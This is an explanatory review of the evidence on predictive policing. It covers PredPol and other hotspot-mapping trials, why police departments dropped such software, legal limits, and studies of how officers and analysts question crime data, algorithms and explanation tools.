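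The trial also can't show whether either map was fair. The analysts and the algorithm worked from the same department's records, so if victims in one neighbourhood reported fewer of their burglaries, both maps would tend to miss burglaries there. Officers had one of the two maps on every day of the trial, so it can't show how either kind changed arrests compared with ordinary patrol. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether arrests were biased in the first place and had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest.

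They limit their conclusion to forecasts based on reported burglaries and car crime, and write that "pessimism may be warranted" for forecasts of offences that depend on officers' discretion.

### Did the maps reduce crime?

Mohler and colleagues, who reported the original trial's results on crime, also tested the accuracy of the algorithm's and the analyst's boxes in two divisions of Kent, England, from January to April 2013. In Maidstone, the algorithm's boxes contained 9.8% of the targeted crimes and the analyst's contained 6.8%. In Sevenoaks, the figures were 6.8% and 4.0%. In Southwest Los Angeles, the researchers compared each method's boxes on days when officers did not have them, and the algorithm's contained 4.7% and the analyst's 2.1%.

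By the method The Markup used for Plainfield, the algorithm's success rate in Southwest would be about 1%, because 46 crimes fell inside roughly 4,680 boxes. On that measure, Southwest, PredPol's best-known success, looks fairly similar to Plainfield, its best-known failure.

Kent's police never sent patrols to the boxes, so that trial has no result on crime reduction, although the R Street Institute credits it with one. The evidence that patrols reduced crime comes only from Los Angeles, where officers went to the boxes whenever they had spare time. The researchers related the number of targeted crimes in a division each day to the minutes that officers spent in boxes:

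daily crimes = usual level in the division + slope × minutes in boxes

On algorithm days, the slope was about −0.00098, or one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes of patrol. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, a 7.4% drop. On analyst days, the slope was −0.00047, a drop of about 3.5% that the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

The data are too noisy to show that the algorithm's maps prevented twice as much crime as the analysts' did, though supporters often interpret the result that way. The slopes differ by about 0.0005, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.0007. In their paper on arrests, Brantingham and colleagues accept that the estimates are too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm did better.

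The patrol minutes were also not random, because the draw decided which map officers had but not how long they used it. On high-crime days, officers have more calls to answer and less time to spend in boxes. Crime would then be higher on days with less patrol, and the slope would be negative even if patrols prevented nothing.

Comparing algorithm days directly with analyst days is safer, and it shows almost no difference. In Foothill, police recorded 346 targeted crimes on the 62 algorithm days and 347 on the 62 analyst days. In North Hollywood, they recorded an average of 8.7 a day on algorithm days and 8.9 on analyst days. The published totals for Southwest leave out some analyst shifts, so they can't be compared this way. A small benefit could still be hidden in the daily variation.

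Two of the seven researchers, Mohler and Brantingham, co-founded PredPol, and three others sat on its advisory board. The remaining two worked for the police forces in the trial.

#### Shreveport

An independent evaluation in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no benefit from predictive maps. The city's police built their own model and tested it in 2012 in three districts, with three similar districts for comparison. RAND, a research organisation, evaluated the trial for its funder, the National Institute of Justice. The model estimated the chance of at least one property crime in the next month in each 400-by-400-foot cell. Maps showed cells with a 40% to 60% chance in orange and those with a higher chance in red. Officers on overtime patrolled the orange and red cells, while the comparison districts used overtime on clusters of recent crimes found on ordinary crime maps.

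Property crime did not fall significantly more in the districts with the model than in the others. RAND's researchers give three possible reasons: the trial was too small to detect a modest effect, the police did not carry out the plan as designed, or the idea itself does not work.

Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on tactics, but those meetings never happened. Officers worked 4,062 hours in the two districts under one command, about 2,000 in each, and 1,172 in the third. Over the trial, monthly hours fell by more than 60%.

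In the first four months, when effort was high, property crime in the first command's two districts fell 35% a month on average compared with their comparison districts. The drop was statistically significant but did not last. Those officers also had a dedicated supervisor and a detective on call, and they questioned neighbours after each crime in a marked cell, so the trial can't separate the effect of the map from the effect of these other measures.

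The districts with the model spent $13,000 to $20,000 less than the others, a saving of 6% to 10%, assuming both groups would otherwise have used similar amounts of overtime. Analysts also found that the marked cells changed so little that they only needed to re-run the model once a month. Here too, the software mostly marked places that had long been busy.

#### The evidence as a whole

CEBCP's *Micro Places*, part of a catalogue of policing studies, rates the Los Angeles and Kent trials as "very rigorous" and "effective", and the Shreveport trial as rigorous with no evidence of an effect. The rating for Los Angeles and Kent looks generous, given how the researchers calculated the reduction in crime. The R Street Institute describes a 2024 review that screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found only six randomised field trials that checked whether crime had moved elsewhere.

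Many departments' claims of success rest on before-and-after figures. In 2013, Atlanta tried PredPol in two zones, where crime fell by 8% and 9% while it rose in the others. The city then bought the software for all its zones. The two zones were not chosen at random, so other changes in policing or in the neighbourhoods could explain the difference.

Some of the more encouraging results come from risk terrain modelling. According to the R Street Institute, evaluations in several American cities found that crime fell when police and their partners acted on these maps. In Newark, New Jersey, the model linked many aggravated assaults to vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned some city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces. The map worked partly because it identified a cause people could act on. Acting on it also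 avoided the feedback loop, because building a house on an empty lot creates no arrest records.

### Why departments stopped using PredPol

By 2021, many of PredPol's customers had stopped using its software. Of the 38 jurisdictions in The Markup's analysis, only 13 replied to its questions, and 11 of those said they had stopped. The most common complaint was that the software wasn't useful. Thomas Mosier, the police chief in Piscataway, called it "a useless tool". The police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said they did not need to pay a company to learn that a local shopping plaza had a shoplifting problem. Rio Rancho, New Mexico, made a similar complaint, according to the R Street Institute.

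Los Angeles, where PredPol began, dropped it in 2020 after the department's inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime. When police explained their decisions, they gave concerns about race as the reason less often. Among the departments that replied to The Markup, only Elgin, Illinois, raised concerns about the disparities The Markup had found.

City councils were more concerned with civil rights. In 2020, Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol was founded, became the first American city to ban predictive policing, and Oakland followed in January 2021. In 2024, some members of Congress asked the Justice Department to stop funding such tools until police could show that they would not use them in discriminatory ways.

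PredPol, by then called Geolitica, was already moving away from forecasting. In 2022 it offered the police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service. Only the most expensive included daily predictions, and the department chose the cheapest.

### What replaced PredPol

Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol software, ResourceRouter. A SoundThinking executive told The Markup that the company had not bought Geolitica's prediction code. SoundThinking already had some forecasting expertise from buying HunchLab in 2018.

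The R Street Institute found in 2026 that standalone predictive policing products had largely disappeared in the United States, while forecasting continued inside larger police software packages. ResourceRouter, for example, assigns patrols to particular beats and shifts. SoundThinking's sales page for it quotes a division chief in South Bend, Indiana, who credits it with reducing violent crime, but a customer's endorsement is much weaker evidence than a trial.

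ResourceRouter handles the records problem differently from PredPol. SoundThinking says it builds a separate risk model for each type of crime and "will not model" crimes that are highly susceptible to enforcement bias. If SoundThinking keeps to its rule, a department can't add drug offences back in, as some of PredPol's customers did. Separate models also prevent common thefts from obscuring rare stabbings, as they can on a pooled map. Neither practice corrects for crimes that victims don't report to the police.

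While American cities were dropping stand-alone maps, the British government decided to build a national one, due by 2030.

### What the law allows

American police can generally use hotspot maps outside the few cities that ban them, but courts haven't settled what officers may do based on one. Legal scholars worry that police could use a prediction to justify stopping someone who has done nothing suspicious. In *United States v. Curry*, a federal appeals court considered a stop that followed from a prediction, but the R Street Institute says courts are only beginning to deal with the question.

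Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling that person or assessing their personality. The ban does not cover hotspot maps because they score cells, not people. The Act also lists high-risk police systems that must meet extra requirements, such as human oversight. That list deals with predictions about people too, so it appears not to cover ordinary hotspot maps.

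The ban would not stop a German police force from using burglary forecasts such as PRECOBS, no matter how incomplete or skewed the force's burglary records were.

A map that also uses information about individuals would be harder to classify. If software profiled a street's residents to score them, then marked the street because their scores were high, the scoring could break the ban even though officers saw only a map. The planned British map may raise a similar question because its likely inputs include the behaviour of known offenders, but the AI Act does not apply to police in Britain.

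## What do police officers and analysts ask about the maps?

Sandhu and Fussey (2020), in *The ‘uberization of policing’*, interviewed 40 members of four British police organisations and found that many were well aware of errors and biases in the data that predictive software learns from. Whether people who use hotspot maps generally question the data more than the algorithm depends on who the users are and what counts as a question about data.

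Suppose an officer looks at a marked cell and asks, "Why there?" The officer might want to know any of these things:

- Which inputs led to this prediction? The software may have marked the cell because of two burglaries last week, or because the street has had a bad year.
- Are those inputs sound? One of the two burglaries may have happened in the next cell, or not at all.
- How does the model calculate? It may count last week's burglary ten times as heavily as one from last spring, or no more heavily.

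Even people who build these systems confuse knowing which variables a model uses with knowing how it works. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns interviewed 27 people who worked on predictive models for public bodies in five countries for *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (2018). One contractor, who had built a score for gang members' risk of knife crime, cut the model from 18,000 variables to eight because it was "important to see how it works". The list of eight variables shows what could have affected a score, but not how the model combined them or whether police had entered the data correctly.

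### What four German analysts wanted to know

Police in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia use a system called SKALA to forecast burglaries. At the start of each week, it estimates how likely burglaries are in each residential quarter. Analysts in the regional departments evaluate the predictions and forward them to patrol units. The model is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees that each sort areas using a series of yes-or-no tests. SKALA doesn't explain its predictions automatically, so departments occasionally send questions to its developers.

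In *Dialogue-based XAI for predictive policing* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Beer, Mindlin and colleagues gave four of these analysts, in three departments, an explanation tool to try in 2025. The tool shows which inputs led a model to a given prediction. The analyst picks an area on a map and clicks ready-made questions, such as which attributes mattered most. One of the researchers first watched the analysts work with that week's real predictions. A few weeks later, the analysts used the tool for about an hour each, with no set task, and then gave interviews.

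The researchers had no access to SKALA's own model, so the tool explained a substitute model, which they trained on historical data to reproduce SKALA's risk labels. The substitute used only 10 of the 120 features, the numbers that describe an area. In some regions it found only a quarter of the areas that SKALA had marked. In others it found half, but nearly four in five of the areas it marked were ones SKALA hadn't marked. An analyst who clicked on a familiar risk area may therefore have read an explanation from a model that hadn't marked that area.

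SKALA also has a higher risk level, which it assigns by separate rules after the model runs. Few areas reach it, so the researchers merged the two levels. Even a perfect explanation of the random forest would not fully explain why an area is in the top category.

The analysts liked the tool partly because it showed them the number of crimes in an area and some socio-economic figures, which they had not been able to see before. These figures are not explanations. One analyst wanted to know why SKALA had left an area unmarked. Another wanted to know when the offences had happened, and another which offence code police had given them, but the tool did not offer either question. The analysts also suggested adding a text box for sending open questions to SKALA's developers.

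Times and offence codes belong to individual records, but the tool mostly gave statistics about groups of records, such as the number of offences within a certain distance and period, and the shortest or average time between them. When one analyst said the attributes would help "if I could understand them", a colleague laughed and agreed. They could not understand the question about which group of features made the result most certain.

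Statistics are also harder to check than the records behind them. In an invented example, police record burglaries in a neighbourhood on the 1st, 4th and 9th of the month. The gaps are three and five days, so the tool reports an average of four. If the entry for the 4th was really a family dispute, like the one behind the alert that the Swiss officer in *Criminal Futures* discarded, the true gap is eight days. An analyst may catch the mistake by looking at the three dated records and their offence codes, but can't catch it from the average alone.

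One analyst wanted explanations in local terms, for example that a quarter is unimportant because its residents have little money: "they can't afford watches and that's why they don't get burgled". Any officer could understand that explanation and repeat it at a briefing, but it would have been a false account of how the stand-in reached its result, because the stand-in's ten features mostly describe past offences.

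That reason also depends on the records being accurate. A poor quarter may have few recorded burglaries because fewer victims have insurance, and so fewer need a police report. An analyst who doubted the data would have asked about this possibility.

However, the study doesn't show that the analysts trusted the records, because nobody prompted them to discuss data quality. The tool's ready-made questions were all about the model's features, and the researchers' interview guide did not ask about data quality.

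#### The uncertainty behind a marked area

Beer and colleagues think clearer wording would solve only part of the problem. They draw on the sociological idea of uncertainty absorption, in which one unit of a large organisation makes a decision from incomplete information and passes on only the decision, so the next unit can treat the matter as settled. SKALA's model absorbs uncertainty for the analysts, who receive a marked quarter without the offences and statistics behind it. Once a tool shows analysts this information, they may have to judge whether it justifies a patrol, a judgement that previously came with the prediction.

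Showing analysts the reasons for a prediction could change who is responsible for it. If an analyst finds the reasons weak and forwards the prediction anyway, it becomes harder to attribute the decision to the software.

The idea is plausible, but this study is weak evidence for it. Beer and colleagues did not test whether explanations changed analysts' decisions. Only four people tried the prototype, and four of the paper's eight authors work for the office that runs SKALA. Some police forces already cope with this uncertainty without an explanation tool, as the Swiss officer did by checking every PRECOBS alert.

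### Patrol officers in Philadelphia

Unlike analysts, patrol officers have to act on the maps. Philadelphia's police tested HunchLab in a randomised experiment from June 2015 to January 2016. The software marked three 500-foot-wide boxes in each district for each shift. Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher describe what officers told the researchers who rode with them on just over 100 eight-hour shifts in *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*.

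Many complaints were about results. One officer said the software had removed a box shortly before a homicide there, and had marked another only after a robbery. Two other officers said a homicide had happened a block outside a box and the boxes had not moved in the days that followed. These two officers seemed to expect retaliation nearby.

The officers' complaint about the homicide was partly a question about how much weight the model gives a new shooting, though they didn't put it that way. The software also had a small random element to make the same boxes less likely to come up every day. Some boxes may therefore have disappeared by chance, and an officer could not have discovered that by checking the records.

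Officers also had little chance of seeing a forecast come true. Ratcliffe and colleagues knew of no case of officers coming across a crime of the predicted type in a box during the shift. Even a very good forecast of where violence is most likely would usually look wrong to officers on patrol.

Other officers rejected the idea of prediction altogether. One said "no computer algorithm can interpret real life". Supervisors asked the researchers whether they really thought a computer could predict anything.

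But the same department accepted ordinary crime maps. One supervisor invited the researchers to look at a district's maps to see "where crime really happens". Those maps used the same data as HunchLab, so if officers had mainly worried about bad records, they should have distrusted both. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that users question the data more than the algorithm.

Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest that crime maps were more acceptable because they show what has already happened and leave officers to interpret it. The maps also didn't determine where officers spent their shifts. Officers assigned to HunchLab's boxes were excused from most calls elsewhere, and some were angry that colleagues had to handle those calls without them. One supervisor said the cars and overtime promised for the experiment never arrived. Some of the hostility to the algorithm was probably a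 reaction to the assignment.

The officers' one objection to the inputs was that their own knowledge was missing. They wanted the researchers to ask street officers where the boxes should go. An officer can make this complaint without doubting the records the software already has.

Some officers liked the boxes. One, who had worked in her district for years, said they took her down streets she had never patrolled. The study can't show how common each view was, because the researchers took notes on open conversations and did not ask everyone the same questions. The researchers also had general instructions to discuss the boxes and the experiment, which may be one reason officers said much more about the boxes than about the records.

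### "We knew that already"

Some British officers complained that they learned nothing new from the software. The head of a digital policing unit told Sandhu and Fussey that shop theft would obviously concentrate in shopping centres. A detective inspector said much the same about predictions of domestic violence. One of Veale and colleagues' interviewees, who built maps inside a police force, found that users were disappointed because the maps looked like the ones they had been drawing with analysts. The modeller thought these users were overlooking the several days of work the software saved.

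In *Chasing Ghosts*, Ratcliffe and McCullagh tested how well police officers in Nottingham knew their hotspots. They surveyed 65 officers in 1998, over 80% of those who worked the streets in three parts of the area. Each officer marked the hotspots for three types of crime on maps of their own patch. The researchers then computed hotspots from police records, using KDE and a statistical test, and counted how many of the officers' marks fell inside them.

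| Type of crime | Marks made by officers | Marks inside a computed hotspot | Share of each patch covered by hotspots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential burglary | 147 | 109 (74%) | 12% to 18% |
| Vehicle crime | 129 | 67 (52%) | 7% to 25% |
| Non-residential burglary | 97 | 40 (41%) | 7% to 19% |

The last column shows roughly how often marks placed at random would have landed in a hotspot, so the officers did much better than chance on all three. But their knowledge was uneven. In discussion groups, they said vehicle crime was "all over the place", although the records showed clear hotspots.

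The officers explained that they rarely went to vehicle crimes. Victims reported most of them to a telephone desk, and an officer attended only if there was a suspect or a chance of fingerprints. One sergeant said an officer might come in to find 20 vehicle crimes and two burglaries on the board, and that the burglaries were much easier to remember. Officers also worried about losing touch with burglary, because the force had begun sending specialists to take the reports.

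The comparison is flawed because the researchers asked about hotspots between August 1997 and February 1998, but the most recent complete records covered April 1996 to April 1997. Officers in the discussion groups did not think the patterns had changed in the meantime.

SKALA and PRECOBS forecast burglary, so if officers elsewhere know their areas in the same way, they have some reason to find those maps obvious. Nottingham's officers would have learned more from a map of vehicle crime. Police in Cumbria, in north-west England, found a similar gap. Officers were searching fields for stolen quad bikes, but records of earlier rural thefts showed that the main roads were the best place to patrol.

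When officers say "we knew that already" about a map, the map may still be wrong because the records behind it may be incomplete. Nottingham's officers learned about burglaries largely from the reports that went into the hotspots, so a burglary that nobody reported would be missing from both the map and the officers' knowledge.

### Who complains about the records?

People who work with data make the clearest complaints about its quality. An officer with experience in analytics told Sandhu and Fussey that police records show how officers categorise crime, not what crime occurs. Another, who worked on a digital policing project, said "poor data in" would mean "poor data out". This officer said stop-and-search records, for example, would direct police towards young Black men because police already stop them disproportionately. A third described the feedback loop as "hotspots get hotter".

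Old data worried some interviewees too. A software developer said the team asked whether police records, especially any from as far back as 1995, were racially biased. A data analyst suggested throwing out old records that reflected such bias, but said forces were obsessed with hoarding as much data as possible.

Some of the complaints came from detectives in specialist units, who said that the software worked poorly for the crimes they handled because victims had long underreported them.

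Sandhu and Fussey's study is the best evidence that users question the data, but its sample favours that result. The researchers found participants through senior staff at police headquarters, and many participants collected or analysed data, developed software or wrote policy on digital policing. The interviewers asked everyone about the limitations of predictive policing, so participants did not raise the subject unprompted. By 2017, they could have read about biased police data in the press. The stop-and-search example was about predicting which people to target, and no quoted participant identifies a wrong record on a particular map.

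Veale and colleagues describe two cases in which police modellers found bad data. One modeller was forecasting human trafficking hotspots from very few reports. After a tip-off, an intelligence officer looked into car washes, and the model began to predict trafficking at car washes. These were discovered incidents, so the forecast showed where police had looked. In the other case, a woman phoned the police whenever her child was out after 10pm, though the child was usually home within about half an hour. A model of missing-person cases learned from her calls that children go missing at 10pm, so the modeller removed them by hand.

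Accurate records can also become a poor guide to risk when circumstances change. The head of a national hotspot project told Veale and colleagues that local intelligence officers reviewed the areas where the software predicted the most crime. They might know, for example, that the council had just changed all the locks in a building that burglars had been targeting.

That project leader found it hard to interest police officers in questions about fairness, because they were focused on where they could catch someone. Instead, the force invited journalists twice a year to see how the algorithms worked.

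For *Beyond Use-Cases*, Kearney, Hron and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 Police Scotland employees about how the force should use data science. Hardly anyone wanted predictive mapping, and staff were more concerned about how the force collects information. One officer said that a misleading section on a national form led colleagues to answer the wrong question. Staff had reported the problem several times, but nothing had changed. Others said that officers were too busy to do more than tick the boxes on a form.

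One Scottish officer asked how a model calculates. The force had used what the officer called a "mysterious calculator" to decide how many officers each area should have. Local staff supplied the figures but were not allowed to see how it worked, and even the divisional commander didn't know. The officer suspected that commanders would have opposed the results if they had understood them.

The calculator set staffing levels, not hotspots, but the complaint shows that officers can care about the method when the result affects their work. Some of Kearney and colleagues' interviewees suggested limiting what officers know about a tool's design and instead showing them how it would make their lives easier.

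### When a colleague explains the map

In the Netherlands, intelligence officers acted as intermediaries between the software and the patrols, and their explanations gradually replaced the software's predictions. The Dutch police introduced their own hotspot system, the Criminal Anticipation System (CAS), in 2013. It predicts crime in cells of 125 by 125 metres for four-hour blocks. Its 50 variables include three years of recorded crime, family income and the distance to the nearest known burglar.

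Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman (2018), in *Hotspots and blind spots*, studied the use of CAS in a large city through 410 hours of observation and 18 interviews. The data scientist who built CAS doubted that officers would want to interpret its output, describing them as "very eager to act and not very eager to think". Someone therefore had to add the "why, what and how" to each prediction. The police gave this job to staff who had previously looked up information for managers and criminal investigators, and called them intelligence officers.

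The intelligence officers were supposed to help patrol officers understand the predictions, but they increasingly used their own judgement to decide where patrols went. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, a later article from the same research, reports a 31-month study of the Dutch system. According to Beer and colleagues' summary, the intelligence officers eventually replaced the software's predictions with their own.

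Patrol officers, meanwhile, came to believe more strongly that the algorithm was objective and superior to human judgement, and they seem to have become less inclined to question it or its data. An officer who asked why a street was on the list would have been given a colleague's reasoning, which may have been better than the model's, but would have credited the software with a person's choice. If a patrol found nothing, it would be hard to tell whether the software or the colleague had been wrong.

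Police in Cumbria also have a person explain the hotspots, but there the briefer explains why the force chose the area. According to the College of Policing's *Using mapping technology to improve briefings about hotspot patrols* (2024), officers hear which types of crime have happened there and some of the area's background, so they can plan their patrols. The analysts who tried the SKALA tool wanted similar details, which a colleague in Cumbria provides without explanation software.

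The practice grew out of a trial with three shifts of officers. The first shift got the usual briefing. The second was told which hotspot to patrol, why the force had chosen it, and that the force would check their movements through their radios. Staff briefing the third shift were told to improve their briefings but did not mention the radio checks. Officers who knew about the checks were more likely to go to their hotspot.

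The trial can't show whether hearing the reasons helped, because the shift that heard them also knew about the radio checks. The College says it is too early to tell whether the new briefings have improved compliance, which was low overall.

### Why inputs are easier to challenge

Officers can challenge crime records because they write many of them. An officer who attended a "burglary" and found that a relative had taken the television can dispute the record with that fact alone. Disputing a model's calculations is much harder, because an officer would need to know, for example, how quickly the model reduces the weight of old crimes, and would need many forecasts to show that the rate was wrong.

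An analyst who finds a bad record can also correct the code or discard the alert the same morning, but nobody at a local station can retrain a random forest or rewrite a vendor's formula. Staff who can't see the method, like the Scottish officer with the calculator, can only object that the answer looks wrong.

This advantage depends on the software showing its inputs in a form officers recognise. PRECOBS operators could check burglaries one by one, whereas the SKALA analysts mostly saw statistics calculated from them. Officers might therefore question the data in one system but give up trying to in another, even if both systems learn from the same police records.

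Officers are also better at spotting a wrong record than a missing one, because they may remember that a recorded break-in never happened but have no memory of a burglary that nobody reported. Even officers who check the data carefully may therefore correct a few marked cells but miss a whole neighbourhood where residents have stopped calling the police.

Support for the claim depends partly on how one classifies the question "Which inputs led to this prediction?" It could count as a question about data, because the SKALA analysts wanted answers about crimes, times and places. But it is also about what the model did, and someone who trusts every record can still ask it. If questioning the data means only doubting whether the inputs are sound, the support comes mainly from British data staff, modellers and the operators who check PRECOBS alerts. Patrol officers in Philadelphia mostly questioned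 the software, and those in the Dutch study trusted it.

None of these studies asked the same people about both the data and the algorithm and counted the answers. They cover different software in different countries over nearly 30 years, and some of the most quoted remarks come from a single person. Controlled tests of explanations can't show what users would ask about either, because the researchers choose what to explain. The occasional questions that police departments send to SKALA's developers would be better evidence, because analysts write them for their own reasons, about predictions they have to act on.

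## Does explaining a map help people judge it?

Patrol officers in Philadelphia tended to dismiss the software's boxes, while those in the Dutch study tended to believe in them. A good explanation should help in both cases by giving officers reasons to follow a sound forecast and reject a poor one. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, a chapter on police use of AI, calls this appropriate reliance, which means neither stubbornly rejecting a recommendation nor complacently accepting it. An explanation that only makes people trust a map more isn't enough, because the map may be wrong.

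### Letting people redraw the map

One way to understand a map is to change its settings and watch the hotspots move. Haque, Weathington and Guha (2019) found in *Exploring the Impact of (Not) Changing Default Settings in Algorithmic Crime Mapping* that professional crime analysts often keep the default settings. They interviewed 13 analysts and six community organisers, and showed most of them prototype maps of crime in Milwaukee, Wisconsin. The maps used k-means, which sorts crimes into a chosen number of groups by distance.

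The researchers grouped the same records using two ways of measuring distance and scored how much the results differed, from 0 for identical groups to nearly 1 for almost no match. For thefts in five groups, the score ranged from 0.03 to 0.31. They call this score a "potential bias index", but it measures how unstable the map is, not whether it treats anyone unfairly.

All the analysts had master's degrees, yet some had never heard of the distance options in their software. One said, "I just point and click". Another had learned on starting the job that the city always has five clusters, so the number of clusters, which affects the map most, came from office tradition.

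In *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, Haque, Saxena and colleagues (2024) then let 60 people in Milwaukee adjust a KDE map themselves. The participants were 39 community members, 14 people with a background in software or data science, and seven police employees who had used crime maps at work. Almost half of the 60 were aged 18 to 21.

The researchers chose the type of crime and the month. Participants could choose among four kernel shapes, four bandwidths and three ways of measuring distance, so the same records could produce 48 versions of each map. They worked through three maps, from one with distinct clusters to one where the clusters blurred together. On each, they estimated the number of hotspots and placed five circles, each showing the area one patrol car could cover.

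Community members and technical participants experimented with the settings, and a few took screenshots to compare versions. None of the seven police participants changed a setting, even when the researchers urged them to. One said the default map was fine because such algorithms usually produce "some satisfactory outcomes".

Haque and colleagues call this anchoring bias, relying too heavily on the first information one sees. It could matter, because the largest available bandwidth was four times the smallest, and in the earlier example, doubling the bandwidth was enough to swap the ranks of cells C and D. But the sample was only seven people. Even if a third of all officers would change a setting, about 6% of samples that size would include none of them. The police participants also wanted things the settings could not provide, such as district boundaries, links between types of crime and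 information from investigations.

The hotspot estimates are harder to interpret. In Haque and colleagues' figures, the technical participants overestimated the number of hotspots most. Their highest estimates were on average 21.2 hotspots too many, compared with 18.3 for the police and 13.6 for community members. Yet Haque and colleagues write that the police overestimated the number while the other two groups came much closer. The researchers had agreed the "actual" numbers among themselves, and a KDE surface has no hotspots to count until someone chooses a cut-off.

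The groups differed more clearly in how they placed the circles. Most community members and technical participants spread them out so that more neighbourhoods would see a patrol. The police put theirs close together so that cars could back each other up, and they asked for more circles. Explaining how the software finds concentrations of crime would not have settled this disagreement, because it was about what patrols are for.

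### What people in Milwaukee asked about the records

Community members doubted whether police reports were true. Several mentioned videos that contradicted officers' accounts. One said that police punish drug use in the city but let suburban users off with a warning, which would fill the records with one group's offences and leave out the other's. Another wanted to know who enters personal information, where, and who can access it.

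The technical participants worried about what happens to the data afterwards. One described the feedback loop, using police tickets as an example. Others said analysts could tweak or cherry-pick data, and wanted someone to check the analysts' work.

The police participants asked how a record had started. One officer said a big part of it was "how was the call actually generated?", because some callers report a person as suspicious and can't say why. The officer thought that when callers couldn't give a reason, it usually meant the person was Black. The department still has to send someone to these calls, and the participants said their real-time maps used calls, not reports.

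*Understanding Law Enforcement and Common Peoples' Perspectives* (Haque, Weathington and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of the same interviews, supports the claim that users question the data more than the algorithm, at least for the public. People without technical training showed little desire to learn how the algorithm worked. They asked how police had collected the data, and one called the data's integrity "the most important thing". The police participants also questioned the data, and one pointed out that a call may go into the system as a robbery and turn out not to be one, but they wanted a basic understanding of the algorithm too.

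The interview design probably encouraged questions about data. The researchers had already explained the map's settings, which may have answered some questions about the algorithm, and they asked participants about the legality, ethics and fairness of the data. Some answers were also about privacy, which is separate from whether the records give a true picture of crime.

Changing the settings could not have answered any of these questions, because all 48 versions used the same recorded crimes and left out any that were not recorded. It did show people that hotspots are estimates, which Haque and colleagues count as a benefit.

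### Text, pictures or both

Most explanation tools describe why the software chose a place, without changing the map. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues tested such explanations on 12 Dutch police officers who had retired in the previous five years and 180 people with no police experience. Each person saw no explanation, a text explanation, a visual one, or both.

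There were eight rounds, each with a three-minute limit for choosing a hotspot to patrol:

1. The participant read invented notes, which included how long they had supposedly worked in the area and what their diary and the intelligence unit suggested. They then picked a hotspot.
2. An AI assistant recommended a hotspot, with or without an explanation. The assistant was fictitious, although participants read that it had learned from ten years of Dutch crime data.
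3. The participant made a final choice and rated their trust in the assistant from −100 to +100. A correct choice earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10.

The text explanation gave the main reason for the choice, a confidence percentage and the share contributed by each of three factors, such as past crime data, geography or the weather. It also described a similar past case.

Among the retired officers, average trust was 61 with the combined explanation and 41 with the other versions. The 12 officers were split among four versions, about three to each, so one unusually trusting or sceptical officer could account for much of that gap. In the larger group of lay users, the type of explanation had no detectable effect on trust, though they rated the visual and combined explanations as more useful than no explanation.

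A separate study of the public suggests why higher trust is a poor sign that an explanation has worked. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) found that explaining a police service's recommendations to citizens raised their trust, whatever form the explanation took. The researchers suggest that people may respond to the effort of explaining, regardless of what the explanation contains. If so, an empty explanation could raise trust as much as a good one.

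#### Did the explanations improve decisions?

No version helped either group choose better. On average, the retired officers picked the correct hotspot in four of the eight rounds, and the lay users in three. Mehrotra and colleagues set in advance the rounds in which the assistant and the notes would be right, so a reader can calculate how well simple strategies would have done.

| Strategy | Correct choices out of 8 |
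|---|---|
| Always follow the assistant | 4 |
| Always follow the notes | 5 |
| Follow the notes when they describe long experience in the area, and otherwise the assistant | 6 |
| Retired officers' average | 4 |
| Lay users' average | 3 |

The most useful clue was how much experience the notes described. The researchers also classed the assistant's expertise as high or low in each round, but the assistant was right in two of the four rounds at each level. If the confidence percentage followed that classification, it could not have helped anyone spot a wrong recommendation. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an uninformative explanation doesn't help than that no explanation could help.

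The researchers had to decide the right answers themselves because, as they point out, nobody can prove a real hotspot correct without complete information about every area. Police have the same problem, so they can't easily learn from experience which explanations to trust.

The retired officers often used the assistant as a second opinion, and half wrote that they had followed their own reasoning first. Lay users more often accepted its answers. Twelve of them said they accepted the answer when an explanation was hard to follow, so for them an unclear explanation had the same effect as a persuasive one.

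Mehrotra and colleagues took their title from one officer's written remark that explanations would not help anyone trust a "fundamentally biased system". The officers as a group were more trusting, and before the experiment they rated their inclination to trust predictive policing systems at 7.2 out of 10 on average. The officer who made the remark also didn't say whether the bias came from the records. A similarly sceptical officer objected that "you cannot train a system to do policing", and better records would not have changed that officer's mind. But the first officer's argument is sound when the records are at fault, since explaining a skewed forecast accurately does not make it less skewed.

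### Advice that officers already agree with

The retired officers' habit of checking the assistant against their own judgement fits the results of a larger experiment with 124 Dutch police officers. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave them up to three short scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the officer had to choose one of two places to cut off the fleeing offenders. Using a hotspot map involves a similar choice about where to send police.

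A mock AI system randomly recommended either the place that interviews had shown officers would favour or the other one. About half of the recommendations came with a reason. For the cash machine robbery, for example, the system might recommend the place near the motorway because robbers often escape that way. The officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

| Recommendation | Average trust without a reason | Average trust with a reason |
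|---|---|---|
| Against officers' usual judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with officers' usual judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers' trust in the advice was about 0.4 points higher when it agreed with their own judgement, a statistically significant difference. Giving a reason for the advice raised trust by only about 0.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust and follow AI advice that confirms what they already think, and that explaining the advice does little to change their minds.

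The conclusion is a little stronger than the numbers support. Even the least welcome recommendations scored above the midpoint of the scale. Officers who trusted the system more were more likely to follow it, but one extra point of trust raised the odds by only about 28%, so the 0.4-point gap would raise them by about 10%. Preferring advice that fits one's experience is also not always a mistake, since an experienced officer may well know how robbers escape.

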